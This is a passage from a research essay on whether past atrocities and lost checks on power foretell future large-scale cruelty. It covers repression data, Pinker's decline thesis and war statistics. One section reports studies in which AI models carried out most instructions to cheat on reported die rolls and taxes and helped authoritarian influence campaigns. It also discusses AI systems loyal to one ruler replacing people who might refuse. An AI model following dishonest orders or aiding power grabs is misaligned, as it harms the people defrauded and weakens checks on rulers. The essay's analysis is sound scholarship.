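| Harff | Freedom from domestic checks | Whether a crisis led to genocide or politicide |
| Davenport and Armstrong | Freedom from domestic checks | Violations of human rights, such as torture and killing |
| Frantz and colleagues | One leader's freedom from checks within a dictatorship | Repression |
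| Mann | Superiority over victims, and settlers' freedom from outside control | Ethnic cleansing |

These differences help to explain why Rummel's curve is steepest among the least free governments, where Davenport and Armstrong's is flat. Studies of repression usually rate each country on a short scale, so a country that murders 10,000 people may get the same worst rating as one that murders a million. Davenport and Armstrong's data also begin in 1976, so they leave out Hitler, Stalin and nearly all of Mao's rule. Rummel pointed out that even the moderate liberalisation after Stalin's and Mao's deaths made mass murder harder. The Soviet Union of the 1960s still locked up dissidents, but it no longer shot hundreds of thousands of people in a year. A small reduction in a government's power may therefore prevent the largest massacres while leaving the police as brutal as before.

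Control over society also increases a government's ability to do harm. A king with no parliament to restrain him but few officials to carry out his orders could not have emptied villages of grain as Mao's government did.

None of the statistical studies measures superiority over victims directly. A useful test would be hard because it would need many cases in which one group could have destroyed another but did not. Mann describes two ways in which ethnic conflicts become murderous, and superiority works differently in each. In one, the weaker side fights because it expects help from abroad, and a wider gap in power might have led it to submit and survive. In the other, the stronger side sees that it can remove its victims at almost no risk. How dangerous superiority is depends heavily on what the stronger side wants. Settlers who wanted land had little use for submission, while an empire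 that wanted taxpayers had a reason to accept it.

### Power or the values of the powerful?

In reply to the commenter who blamed the Mongol conquests on unequal power, David Althaus and his co-authors put more weight on the values of the powerful, which they said would be crucial if superintelligent AI made the imbalance of power almost unlimited. The commenter answered in the same online discussion that values change, and nobody can guarantee that a benevolent ruler or machine will stay benevolent. The commenter added that being able to correct one that does not want correction is itself a form of power. On this view, keeping the powerful benevolent and keeping power spread out are the same problem.

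Another participant objected that unequal power had also produced some good. He thought Western conquest was terrible overall but had spread a valuable philosophical tradition. The commenter answered that monopolies stagnate too, and that moderate inequality is probably best for progress.

Harff's figures give each side some support. A country in crisis has about a .09 probability of mass killing if autocracy is its only risk factor, and .07 if its only risk factor is that its rulers hold an exclusionary ideology. Her odds ratios imply a probability of about .20 if it has both. But Harff assumes in her model that the factors' effects multiply, so it cannot show whether dangerous values would do much harm under strong checks. Exclusionary ideologies were also twice as common in autocracies as in democracies, perhaps because elections keep some people who hold them out of office.

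The commenter is right that good values are a fragile protection if nothing else restrains a ruler. He can change his mind, and someone else will eventually succeed him. But sharing power protects only those who get some of it. In California, thousands of settlers shared political power, which made things worse for the native people, who had none. Farmed animals can never hold political power, however widely people share it.

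## Which limits on past cruelty could greater power remove?

Cruel rulers who faced no domestic check, such as courts or elections, have still run short of money, staff or time. If these shortages were a major restraint, past atrocities understate what the same people would have done with greater means.

### What has stopped or slowed atrocities

Death limits what a torturer can do to any one person. Damiens's agony lasted only hours because he died. Jozef Gabčík, one of the agents who killed Heydrich, killed himself in the crypt of a Prague church before the Gestapo could question him.

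Guards and informers cost money. By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and more than 170,000 informers, together roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. Even so, the Stasi could not follow most people most of the time, because somebody had to steam open each letter and listen to each recording.

Subordinates may refuse to take part in cruelty, or tell outsiders about it. Individual refusals did little to stop the killings by Reserve Police Battalion 101, but leaks helped interrupt another Nazi killing programme. From early 1940, doctors in Germany gassed more than 70,000 disabled patients. Word spread through relatives and hospital staff, and on 3 August 1941 Bishop Clemens von Galen condemned the killings in a sermon. Hitler halted the gassings three weeks later, although doctors went on killing patients less visibly, with drugs and starvation.

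Victims also flee or fight back. About three million people left East Germany before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue revolted in 1791, and by 1804 they had ended slavery there and founded Haiti.

Some cruelty has stopped because a ruler died. In early 1953 the Soviet police were building a case against a group of mostly Jewish doctors, whom they accused of murdering Soviet leaders. Stalin died in March, and his successors freed the doctors a month later.

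Foreign armies have ended some of the worst regimes. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and that invasions, not domestic protest, brought down the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Protest did help bring down milder communist governments in 1989, once Moscow made clear that it would not send troops. But rescuing victims was not the invaders' main aim. Vietnam was responding to Cambodian attacks on its villages, and the United States entered the Second World War only after Japan bombed Pearl Harbor. A regime that confined its cruelty to its own people might have lasted longer.

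### What technology has already changed

Watching people now takes much less work. In Xinjiang, in western China, a police computer system combines data from checkpoints, cameras and phones. According to a government bulletin that journalists published in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious in a single week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's term for its internment camps. East Germany's Stasi could hardly have drawn up such a list in a week. The police in Xinjiang still needed people to make the arrests and guard the camps, so technology has reduced the work of finding victims more than the work of holding them.

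Escape has become harder in some places. The number of North Koreans reaching South Korea fell from nearly 3,000 in 2009 to fewer than 100 a year in 2021 and 2022. North Korea had closed its border during the pandemic and built long stretches of new fence, and China had put more cameras on its side.

Nuclear weapons have made rescue by a foreign army less likely. Althaus and co-authors argue that North Korea gets away with abusing its people partly because it can threaten enormous damage, although its economy is worth only about $30 billion a year. This is probably right, but the country was just as brutal for decades before its first nuclear test in 2006. Even then, its artillery and its alliance with China made an invasion very dangerous.

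Medicine can postpone a victim's death. American military staff at Guantánamo Bay force-fed prisoners on hunger strike through tubes in their noses. The stated aim was to save their lives, but a crueller government could use the same method to prolong a punishment. Medicine has done less to extend the lives of rulers. Althaus and his co-authors suggest that radical life extension, or copying a brain onto a computer, might one day let a dictator rule indefinitely, but neither exists.

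Leaks are the clearest case of a limit that technology has strengthened. In 2013 a Syrian military photographer smuggled out more than 50,000 images, many of them showing prisoners who had died in Assad's custody. When a militia captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher in October 2025, researchers found signs of mass killing in satellite images within days. Neither set of images stopped the killing, and most people who saw them had little influence over the killers. Bishop von Galen, by contrast, spoke to people whose support Hitler needed during a war.

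### Would machines refuse?

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Thousands of armed police and soldiers stood ready, but nobody in the city gave the order to attack. *AI-enabled coups*, an article by the research organisation Forethought, argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads some power through society. Sufficiently advanced AI systems that were loyal to one person could replace all of these people.

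Armed forces are already interested in partial versions of this. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) says promoters present AI agents as a way to do more with fewer people in intelligence analysis and battle management. It argues that such agents leave human judgment with little real effect on this work. An officer who approves a machine-picked target may not know enough to object.

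Replacing people with machines removes this limit only if the machines do what people would have refused to do. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave. In a passage that *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes, the constitution tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

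A model may not do what a company wants it to do. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and AI models respond to dishonest instructions. In the first task, 390 people wrote instructions for reporting ten die rolls, where higher reports earned more money. Another 975 people and four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) then received the instructions. The second task was to declare income, and the tax went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, people carried out about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95 percent of them in the die task and 60 percent in the tax task.

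The models cheated less when the researchers added a warning. A general reminder about fairness and integrity helped somewhat, but an outright ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best. A ruler would have no reason to add such a ban, so this result offers little reassurance about rulers.

People may also be more willing to act dishonestly when they give the orders to a machine. In experiments, about 95 percent of people were honest when they reported their own die rolls, but only about 15 percent chose complete honesty when they could instead set a dial for a machine, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Organisers of past atrocities usually had to tell subordinates what they wanted, even if they used euphemisms, and a subordinate who understood could refuse or tell others. Someone who gives a machine a broad goal may never have to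 state the crime.

Cheating for a few cents is very different from violence, however, and AI companies have since replaced all four models. There is little evidence about whether models would obey violent orders. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) found hardly any published work that tests language models against the laws of war, and singled out one study of whether they refuse unlawful targeting orders. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which models playing the volunteers in Milgram's obedience experiments gave escalating shocks, much as the volunteers had. But the models' training data probably included descriptions of Milgram's experiments, so the models may only have been reproducing the behavior described there.

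Tests of newer models show that a model's refusals can protect a government as well as restrain it. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, gave 17 models requests based on real influence campaigns by authoritarian states, and most of the models helped at least some of the time. But when the claims were factually grounded and critical of China, all but one of the Chinese-developed models complied far less often, by 55 to 78 percentage points, than they did with similar harmless claims. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users get around unjust and illegitimate rules. What a model refuses depends largely on whoever trains it, whereas a soldier's conscience may come from his family or his church, which the government does not fully control.

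### A simple model of cost and motive

The effect of removing a limit depends on what the perpetrator wants. The total suffering he causes, *S*, is roughly the number of victims (*N*) times the average intensity of their suffering (*I*) times how long it lasts (*T*):

*S* = *N* × *I* × *T*

Suppose he has a budget *B* and it costs *c* to hold one victim for a year. He can then afford *B*/*c* victim-years. He may also want only a certain number, *W*. He will stop at whichever figure is lower, so

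*S* = *I* × min(*B*/*c*, *W*).

In an example with invented numbers, two rulers each have $1 billion to spend and treat their prisoners equally badly. The first wants to stay in power. He needs to lock up 5,000 opponents for ten years, until their movement collapses, so his *W* is 50,000 prisoner-years. The second believes that the wicked should suffer forever, so his *W* has no upper limit.

| Yearly cost of one prisoner | Prisoner-years that $1 billion buys | Ruler who wants to stay in power | Ruler who wants endless punishment |
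|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| $20,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| $2,000 | 500,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| $20 | 50 million | 50,000 | 50 million |

While prisons are expensive, the two rulers behave identically, so a historian could not tell them apart by counting prisoners. Halving the cost from $40,000 to $20,000 doubles the suffering under both. If the cost then falls a thousandfold, suffering grows a thousandfold under the second ruler but stays the same under the first.

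The number of victims and their lifespans would eventually limit the second ruler. If he considers 100,000 people wicked and each has 50 years to live, he can impose at most 5 million prisoner-years, however cheap his prisons become. To go further, he would have to keep his victims alive longer or find new ones. He would also have to stay in power. DiGiovanni argues that rulers who want others to suffer could keep causing that suffering indefinitely if they established stable rule.

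The first ruler's instrumental motive can lack a stopping point too. When arrests become easier, he may lock up people he would once have ignored. The authorities in Xinjiang, for example, investigated people for using a particular file-sharing app. Torture can also produce new suspects faster than the police can arrest the old ones. And a ruler as suspicious as Stalin may never feel safe, however many opponents he has killed.

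Even a desire for suffering as an end in itself can have limits. A sadist who wants to watch his victims can do so for only so many hours a day. A man who wants one particular enemy to suffer forever needs unlimited time but only one victim. Althaus and his co-authors think the worst case is a moral cause pursued without restraint, and quote the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote of fanaticism that "it is never glutted". They argue that selfish desires run out sooner, because a selfish person would gain little from the resources of a second galaxy.

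The model also gives both rulers the same budget, which probably exaggerates the danger from the second. A ruler who fears for his life will spend almost anything on prisons, while someone with a vague wish for eternal justice might not give up a week's income for it. The survey about eternal punishment doesn't show how much people would give up for it, because they could agree with the statement without giving up anything. But if punishment became cheap enough, even a small budget would buy a lot of it. Great wealth could also enlarge the budget. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests that very rich people may turn to whichever of their desires take the most to satisfy, since they have already satisfied the others.

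### Will intended harm come to dominate?

Natural and accidental harms cause most suffering today. Althaus and his co-authors think deliberate harm will plausibly overtake them as technology lets powerful people prevent the harms they do not want. A person can love wild nature, for example, without needing animals to die of disease.

The argument concerns cruelty's share of suffering, which can rise while total suffering falls. Suppose that accidents and side effects cause 990 of every 1,000 units of suffering and deliberate cruelty causes the other 10. If technology prevents all but one unit of the unintended suffering, cruelty's share rises from 1 percent to 91 percent, but total suffering falls from 1,000 units to 11. The argument supports concern about s-risks only if cruelty also grows enormously in absolute terms, which requires motives with no stopping point and the power to act on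 them. Althaus and his co-authors argue that fanatics could cause suffering on an astronomical scale even if they controlled only 1 percent of the reachable universe.

The philosopher MacAskill is more hopeful. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that people sometimes do good things because they are good, but "rarely produce bad things just because they are bad". Persson and Savulescu quote and accept this claim in *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024). MacAskill thinks that even the worst atrocities were typically a means to something else or a side effect, and that sadistic acts may partly serve to maintain power and signal status. He concludes that the best possible futures are much more likely than the worst.

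Much of the history supports him. Leopold wanted rubber, Mao wanted grain and steel, and Stalin's interrogators wanted confessions. But his claim does not cover people who want wrongdoers to suffer. They think that suffering is just, not bad, so they can pursue it for its own sake with a clear conscience. DiGiovanni notes that this wish is common, whereas few people want suffering to increase indiscriminately.

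Abundance should weaken many instrumental reasons for cruelty. A company with a cheap synthetic substitute has no reason to force people to collect rubber. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if most people cared little about a group's welfare but could improve it cheaply, the minority who did care could pay them to do so.

Wealth would not remove every instrumental reason for cruelty, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves worry that someone who does not care about animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them to extort resources from someone who does. They warn that, on many moral views, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the value of an otherwise good future. Leopold's soldiers used this kind of extortion when they held women hostage for rubber. It works because somebody cares about the victims, and a richer protector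 is a more tempting target. If sadistic acts partly serve power and status, as MacAskill suggests, more wealth for everybody would not satisfy that motive, because not everyone can have the highest rank.

Persson and Savulescu raise a different objection, arguing that causing harm is much easier than doing good. Anyone with a car could kill a crowd of people today, but hardly anyone could save as many. People who are only trying to benefit themselves and those close to them will therefore often do great harm to others, as a means, as a side effect or by mistake. If this is right, it also counts against Althaus and his co-authors, who expect unintended harm to fade as technology improves. Persson and Savulescu expect the effects of powerful technology to be harder to foresee, because they spread across the world and far into the future.

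However, their examples show how easy it is to kill more than how easy it is to cause lasting suffering. A nuclear war could kill billions of people, but the dead do not suffer. Keeping people alive and in severe pain for decades takes food, buildings and medical care, which someone has to keep paying for. Hunger and disease among survivors would need no such effort, so a mistake could still leave many people miserable for a long time. And factory farms do pay to keep billions of suffering animals every year, because the animals are worth more than their upkeep costs.

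## Has large-scale cruelty declined?

Over the past three centuries, governments have gained far more money, staff and technology, yet most have outlawed cruelties they once practised openly. If restraints usually grow along with power, that casts serious doubt on step 4 of the argument from precedent. *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), by the psychologist Steven Pinker, makes the best-known case that violence has declined. He writes that the present may be "the most peaceable era in our species' existence" (quoted in Harvard Gazette, 2011).

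### Pinker's evidence

Some of Pinker's evidence is about laws. In 1750 slavery was legal in most of the world, and Mauritania, the last country to abolish it, did so in 1981. European rulers banned judicial torture, although Langbein thinks courts already had less need of it. England had more than 200 capital offences in the early nineteenth century and only a handful by 1861.

The rest is about violent deaths. In Cook's interview *History and the Decline of Human Violence*, Pinker cites a 35-fold fall in European homicide since the Middle Ages and describes a "Long Peace" since 1945, in which the most powerful states have largely avoided fighting one another. He credits strong governments, trade and, above all, Enlightenment humanism.

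The legal evidence counts laws, not victims, so a country that bans torture counts as reformed even if its police still practise it. Critics have pointed to human trafficking and to American torture of terrorism suspects. Pinker, in *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, replies that a secret, illegal practice in some countries is very different from an open one that nearly everyone approves of. That is right about slavery, because although millions of people are still in forced labour, no government's courts will help an owner recover one who escapes. It is less convincing about torture, because Stalin's police tortured more people in two years than many courts had in centuries. None of these measures covers the growing number of farmed animals.

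### Deaths or deaths per head?

Pinker's figures for homicide are rates per 100,000 people. When he compares atrocities from different centuries, he divides the deaths by the world's population at the time, which makes old events such as the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China look much larger. The death tolls below come from *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015), except the third, which is the middle estimate divided by ten because Cirillo and Taleb warn that it could be ten times too high.

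| Event | Deaths | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| An Lushan, highest estimate | 36 million | 15% |
| An Lushan, middle estimate | 13 million | 5.4% |
| An Lushan, a tenth of the middle estimate | 1.3 million | 0.5% |
| Second World War | 73 million | 3.2% |

The Second World War killed far more people on any of these estimates. Which was deadlier relative to population depends on how historians interpret Chinese tax records. The recorded population fell sharply after the rebellion, perhaps partly because fewer officials were left to count people.

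Pinker gives two reasons for preferring rates. A larger population contains more potential murderers and despots, so if the number of victims stays the same as the population grows, something must be restraining them. And if only absolute numbers mattered, halving the population would be better than cutting the murder rate by a third. The first reason justifies using rates as evidence about how people behave. The second shows that having few victims isn't enough to make a society good, but the number still matters. S-risks are defined by the total amount of suffering, which can grow even while each person's risk falls.

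The journalist Elizabeth Kolbert objected that Pinker ranked the Arab slave trade, which lasted more than a thousand years, above a world war that lasted six. Pinker answered that killing that lasts longer is worse. But he also says the right question is how likely a person alive at the time was to become a victim, and by that standard Kolbert has a point. Suppose a slave trade kills 20 million people over 1,000 years, in a world of 400 million. Pinker's method gives it a score of 5 percent, but someone who lives for 40 of those years has only a 0.2 percent chance of dying in it. A six-year war that kills 60 million out of 2.3 billion gets a lower score, 2.6 percent, although it is much more dangerous to live through.

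### How much do quiet decades prove?

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, who study extreme risks, collected 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years that each killed more than 3,000 people. They found that war deaths have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning a few extreme events account for most of the total. They estimate that among large wars, one ten times as deadly is only about 4.6 times as rare. We can therefore learn little about the average death toll from most wars, because it depends on a few enormous ones that may not have happened yet. Cirillo and Taleb calculate that the true average for large conflicts is about twice the recorded average.

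They also found that large wars since 1500 are consistent with random timing at a constant rate. If a catastrophe happens at random about once a century, the chance of none in *t* years is

*P* = e^(−*t*/100).

For 80 years, this is e^(−0.8), or about 45 percent. So a world that had not become any safer would still have nearly an even chance of a quiet spell as long as the one since 1945. The quiet would have to last 300 years before that chance fell below 5 percent. The assumption of one per century is close to Cirillo and Taleb's data, in which conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average. (When they scale deaths to today's population, the gap is only 35 years, but then the Korean War counts too, so the recent quiet is also shorter.)

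People have mistaken such a gap for progress before. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods to which Cirillo contributed, quotes a Victorian writer who marvelled that Britain had gone nearly forty years without war until the recent outbreak of hostilities. The same review goes too far in saying that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically". Eighty quiet years would be certain if such wars had become impossible, and 45 percent likely if nothing had changed. The quiet is therefore weak evidence for the hopeful view, favouring it by up to 2.2 to 1. Cirillo and Taleb also go too far when they conclude that humanity is as violent as ever. Their test could easily miss a real decline, and they say elsewhere in the paper that the data favour neither side.

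Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, reached a similar result with better records over a shorter period. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) finds that the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 closely fit a simple model with no trend. In a 2018 paper, Clauset estimated that the postwar peace would need to last another 100 to 140 years to stand out statistically. He allows that opposite trends might cancel out and hide a real change. His data also exclude civil wars, which are about three times as common.

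The political scientist Bear Braumoeller found in *Only the Dead* (2019) that states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but that wars had not become less deadly relative to the populations fighting them. If half as many wars begin and each is as likely as before to grow into a catastrophe, catastrophic wars will happen half as often, but the worst possible war will be just as bad.

Pinker had already replied in 2012 to an earlier essay by Taleb, saying that his book discusses heavy-tailed wars at length and that he was describing a past decline, not promising that it would continue. He says the same in his answers to readers, and it is a fair defence of the book. But he also writes in those answers that the absence of large wars in recent decades "needs to be explained", while the statisticians argue that it may not need explaining. He also suggests that the world had a run of terrible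 luck in the middle of the twentieth century, when Hitler, Stalin and Mao all took power. If chance did that much to cause the peak, part of the later decline was the end of that bad luck.

These objections apply to wars and mass killings. They weaken the evidence on homicide much less, because no single event can change the long-term rate much, and they hardly affect the evidence that slavery became illegal.

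### Was the abolition of slavery likely or lucky?

Pinker credits abolition mostly to ideas. He says that Christians had accepted slavery for more than 1,500 years, that opposition took off with John Locke and other Enlightenment philosophers, and that the Quakers joined it late. The chronology doesn't fit very well, because Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested against slavery in 1688, a year before Locke published his *Two Treatises of Government*. Locke had also owned shares in a slave-trading company. Still, moral campaigning clearly mattered in Britain, where about 400,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792.

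The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain abolished slavery when its sugar colonies were no longer worth protecting. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that suppressing the trade cost Britain nearly 2 percent of national income a year for sixty years. Economic decline is therefore a poor explanation for Britain's decision. Wealth may still have helped, because it let Parliament pay £20 million in compensation to slaveholders, though none to the people they had enslaved.

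Enslaved people also made slavery harder to maintain. They ended it themselves in Haiti, and in Jamaica as many as 60,000 rebelled in December 1831. Less than two years later, Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire. Colonial governments had crushed earlier revolts, including a large one in Jamaica in 1760, and abolition had not followed. But by 1831 many British voters already opposed slavery, and the revolt and the savage executions that followed made delaying abolition look dangerous.

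If campaigners ended slavery because they had a better argument, other societies that allowed open debate would probably have reached the same conclusion eventually, and other cruelties might end in the same way. If slavery ended because it stopped paying, abolition was likely wherever hiring workers became cheaper than forcing them to work, but it could be undone if force became profitable again. If revolts ended it, that offers hope only to victims who can fight back. Farmed animals can't, and prisoners under a sufficiently powerful government might not be able to either.

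A fourth view is that abolition depended on events that could easily have gone differently. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that losing the American colonies gave Britons a reason to prove their virtue. The loss also removed from the empire many slaveholders who would otherwise have joined the Caribbean planters in resisting reform. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill draws on Brown's work to argue that slavery could have lasted much longer.

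However, the movement against slavery did not depend on one country. Vermont banned adult slavery in 1777, Pennsylvania began gradual abolition in 1780 and Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade, all before Britain acted. But these places shared books, churches and trade, so they are closer to one case than to four. A more independent example is the Chinese emperor Wang Mang, who banned the sale of slaves in AD 9 and withdrew the ban three years later. Once Britain, which had the strongest navy, had turned against slavery, abolition elsewhere became much more likely. In 1850, for instance, British warships entered Brazilian ports to seize slave ships, and Brazil soon stopped importing enslaved Africans. But there are too few independent cases to say how likely it was that any great power would turn against slavery in the first place.

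### The record to 2026

Pinker's book came out near the end of a relatively peaceful period. According to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026), organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025. The program counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state, the most in records going back to 1946. Eight of these were between states, up from two in 2023. The war between Russia and Ukraine alone killed at least 94,700 people.

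These numbers come to about 3 deaths per 100,000 people worldwide, compared with more than 500 a year during the Second World War, though the wartime figure includes more deaths from hunger and disease. The world is still far less violent than it was in the 1940s, but the trend has changed direction since 2011.

The program also counted about 76,500 deaths in one-sided violence, meaning attacks on civilians by governments or organised groups. That is more than five times the 2024 figure and the most since the Rwandan genocide. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, puts deaths from all organised violence in 2024 at 188,000, so the total rose by about 57,000. Deaths in one-sided violence rose by more than 60,000, so deaths from other organised violence fell slightly. Uppsala's researchers attribute the rise in one-sided violence mainly to killings in one Sudanese city, El Fasher.

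The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army since April 2023, besieged El Fasher for about 18 months. The UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan (2026) reports that the RSF kept out food until people ate animal feed and soaked hides. Researchers at Yale identified more than 31 kilometres of earth walls around the city, which helped the RSF stop people from leaving. After the RSF captured the city in late October 2025, its fighters carried out mass killings and rapes. Survivors heard them say they would kill every Zaghawa they found. The mission concluded that the RSF intended to destroy the Zaghawa and Fur communities in whole or in part. Amnesty International, in allAfrica's *RSF Atrocities in El Fasher 'A Stain on the Conscience of Humanity'* (2026), called the campaign crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing, neither of which requires proof of that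 intent.

Nobody knows how many people died. allAfrica's *'El Obeid Must Not Become the Next Crime Scene' Warn UN Investigators* (2026) gives a UN figure of more than 6,000 in three days. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs the Yale group, told a British parliamentary committee that as many as 60,000 people may have been murdered in October and November. His *Written Testimony* (2026) bases this partly on more than 150 piles in satellite images that looked like groups of bodies. The two figures are very far apart, even allowing for the different periods they cover. Uppsala's worldwide total probably depends heavily on which estimate is closer to the truth.

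The killing was foreseeable. Raymond's group published nearly 70 reports during the siege, and the UN Security Council demanded in June 2024 that the RSF lift it, but no one took effective measures to protect the civilians. By July 2026 the RSF had surrounded another city, El Obeid, and was attacking its power supply. Amnesty International USA's *Sudan* (2026) reported in November that drone strikes there had killed dozens of people. The army, which holds El Obeid, has been arresting people arbitrarily, according to Global Issues' *Civilians in Sudan's El Obeid trapped between drones and incarceration* (2026).

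Democracy has also declined, though how much again depends on what is counted. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, asks thousands of experts to rate countries' institutions. In V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) find that democracy has fallen to its 1995 level if every country counts equally, and to its 1978 level if every person does, largely because of India. They classify 74 percent of people as living in autocracies. The number of liberal democracies, which have strong courts and legislatures as well as fair elections, fell from 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025. This fall may be the most worrying result, because Davenport and Armstrong found that democracy reduces repression only above a fairly high level.

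V-Dem's index of physical violence combines ratings of torture and political killing by governments. Since 2015, torture has become substantially worse in 33 countries, making it one of the 20 indicators that have worsened in the most countries. Political killing is not among those 20. Experts' ratings may partly reflect general pessimism. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng found little global decline in more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections.

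### What could reverse quickly

Legal slavery seems to be the hardest of these cruelties to restore. An owner needs buyers, courts and police who accept that one person can own another, and no recognised government's courts or police now do. Still, Napoleon restored slavery in French colonies in 1802, eight years after France abolished it. In 2014 Islamic State enslaved thousands of Yazidi women and girls within weeks of capturing their towns, and issued price lists for them. It lost its territory within five years, and no government copied it.

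Other forms of forced labour have come back on a much larger scale. The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany each forced millions of people to work within about a decade of deciding to, without reviving private ownership of slaves. Torture can return even faster, because police need only a room and superiors who don't object.

Homicide rates usually change over decades. The American rate doubled between 1960 and 1980 and later fell. Pinker admits that experts have repeatedly failed to predict crime. Deaths from war and massacre can multiply within a year, as they did in Sudan. Pinker expects slavery and the burning of heretics to stay abolished, but he considers civil wars and wars involving non-democracies too dependent on individual leaders to forecast.

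Restraints on governments fall somewhere in between. Nord and colleagues report that countries that have become less democratic in recent decades have typically taken about ten years to fall very far. But they estimate that the United States lost a third of its score for legislative checks on the president in 2025 alone, while its score for elections stayed about the same.

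## How can reasoning from atrocities to the future go wrong?

Optimists and pessimists both predict whether the lost checks on governments will return by projecting some set of past cases forward. Their choice of cases, and what they measure in them, can make the future look much worse or much better than the evidence justifies.

### Studying only the atrocities

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) explains why looking only at what genocides have in common can't test what causes them. Even if every genocide followed a war, war might have little to do with causing them, and nobody could tell without checking how many wars passed without a genocide.

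In one of Geddes's examples, scholars had noticed that five fast-growing countries, including South Korea and Brazil, all kept tight control over workers, and concluded that this control helped growth. Geddes rated labour repression on a four-point scale in countries across the developing world. In East Asia, where growth was unusually fast, repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Across the whole sample it accounted for only 7 percent, and countries with more repression tended to grow slightly more slowly. Governments in slow-growing countries repressed workers just as often, but scholars trying to explain growth had not studied them.

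Another example is closer to atrocities. The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued, mainly from France, Russia and China, that foreign military threats set off revolutions where landowners and peasant villages were independent enough. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with similar landowners and villages. She found eight serious military defeats, and a revolution followed within 20 years in only one case, Bolivia's defeat in 1935. She accepts that her measures were rough and that neither test is a refutation. She also thinks close study of chosen cases is a good way to discover possible causes but a poor way to test them.

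Scott Straus designed his comparison of African crises to avoid the mistake of studying only genocides. In an interview with The Fletcher Forum of World Affairs, *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2016), he says that earlier scholars compared Rwanda with Bosnia, Cambodia and the Holocaust, and arrived at theories that fit far more countries than had a genocide. Straus added "negative cases", which *Killing Campaigns* describes as situations where theory would predict genocide but none took place. His were Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal. Studying them drew his attention to restraints, which are hard to see in a study of genocides because they failed there. Some leaders held back because mass violence would have wrecked the economy that paid for their government, and others did not control enough territory to carry it out.

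Five countries are more useful for building a theory than for testing one. But Straus said in that interview that Myanmar looked more at risk than the Central African Republic, and Sudan and South Sudan more than Congo. Myanmar's army attacked the Rohingya the following year, and the massacre in El Fasher, Sudan, took place in 2025. Straus made these guesses in advance, though they were not difficult because both countries had a recent history of such violence.

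### How little a list of atrocities moves the odds

We can use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs in light of evidence, to calculate the error from leaving out cases where no atrocity occurred. Suppose there are two hypotheses. One is that mass cruelty needs a rare combination of conditions, such as an unchecked ruler, a war and a fanatical creed. The other is that it usually follows from unchecked power alone.

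A reader who considers them equally likely now studies a history of the worst atrocities and finds that nearly all the rulers responsible were unchecked. If cruelty follows from power, the chance of such a record is, say, 90 percent. But if cruelty needs rare conditions, the chance is still 80 percent, because unchecked power is one of those conditions. The odds in favour of the power hypothesis therefore change from 1 to

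1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125,

which is a probability of 53 percent.

The reader then picks an unchecked ruler at random and finds that the ruler committed no mass atrocity. Suppose that would happen 30 percent of the time if cruelty follows from power and 90 percent of the time if it needs rare conditions. The odds that cruelty follows from power then fall to 1.125 × 0.3 ÷ 0.9 = 0.375.

| Evidence so far | Probability that cruelty follows from unchecked power | Chance that the next unchecked ruler commits a mass atrocity |
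|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% |
| A history of the worst atrocities | 53% | 42% |
| The same history and one quiet ruler | 27% | 26% |

In this example, one unchecked ruler who committed no atrocities changes the forecast more than a long record of atrocities does. The numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever both hypotheses predict the atrocities about equally well, provided the ruler is picked at random. Harff chose Saudi Arabia specifically as a counterexample to Rummel, so it is weak evidence about how often unchecked rulers kill.

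### Counting the dead

Death tolls don't measure how badly or how long people suffered, so they miss most of the suffering in a country like North Korea, where the government keeps most people in misery without killing them.

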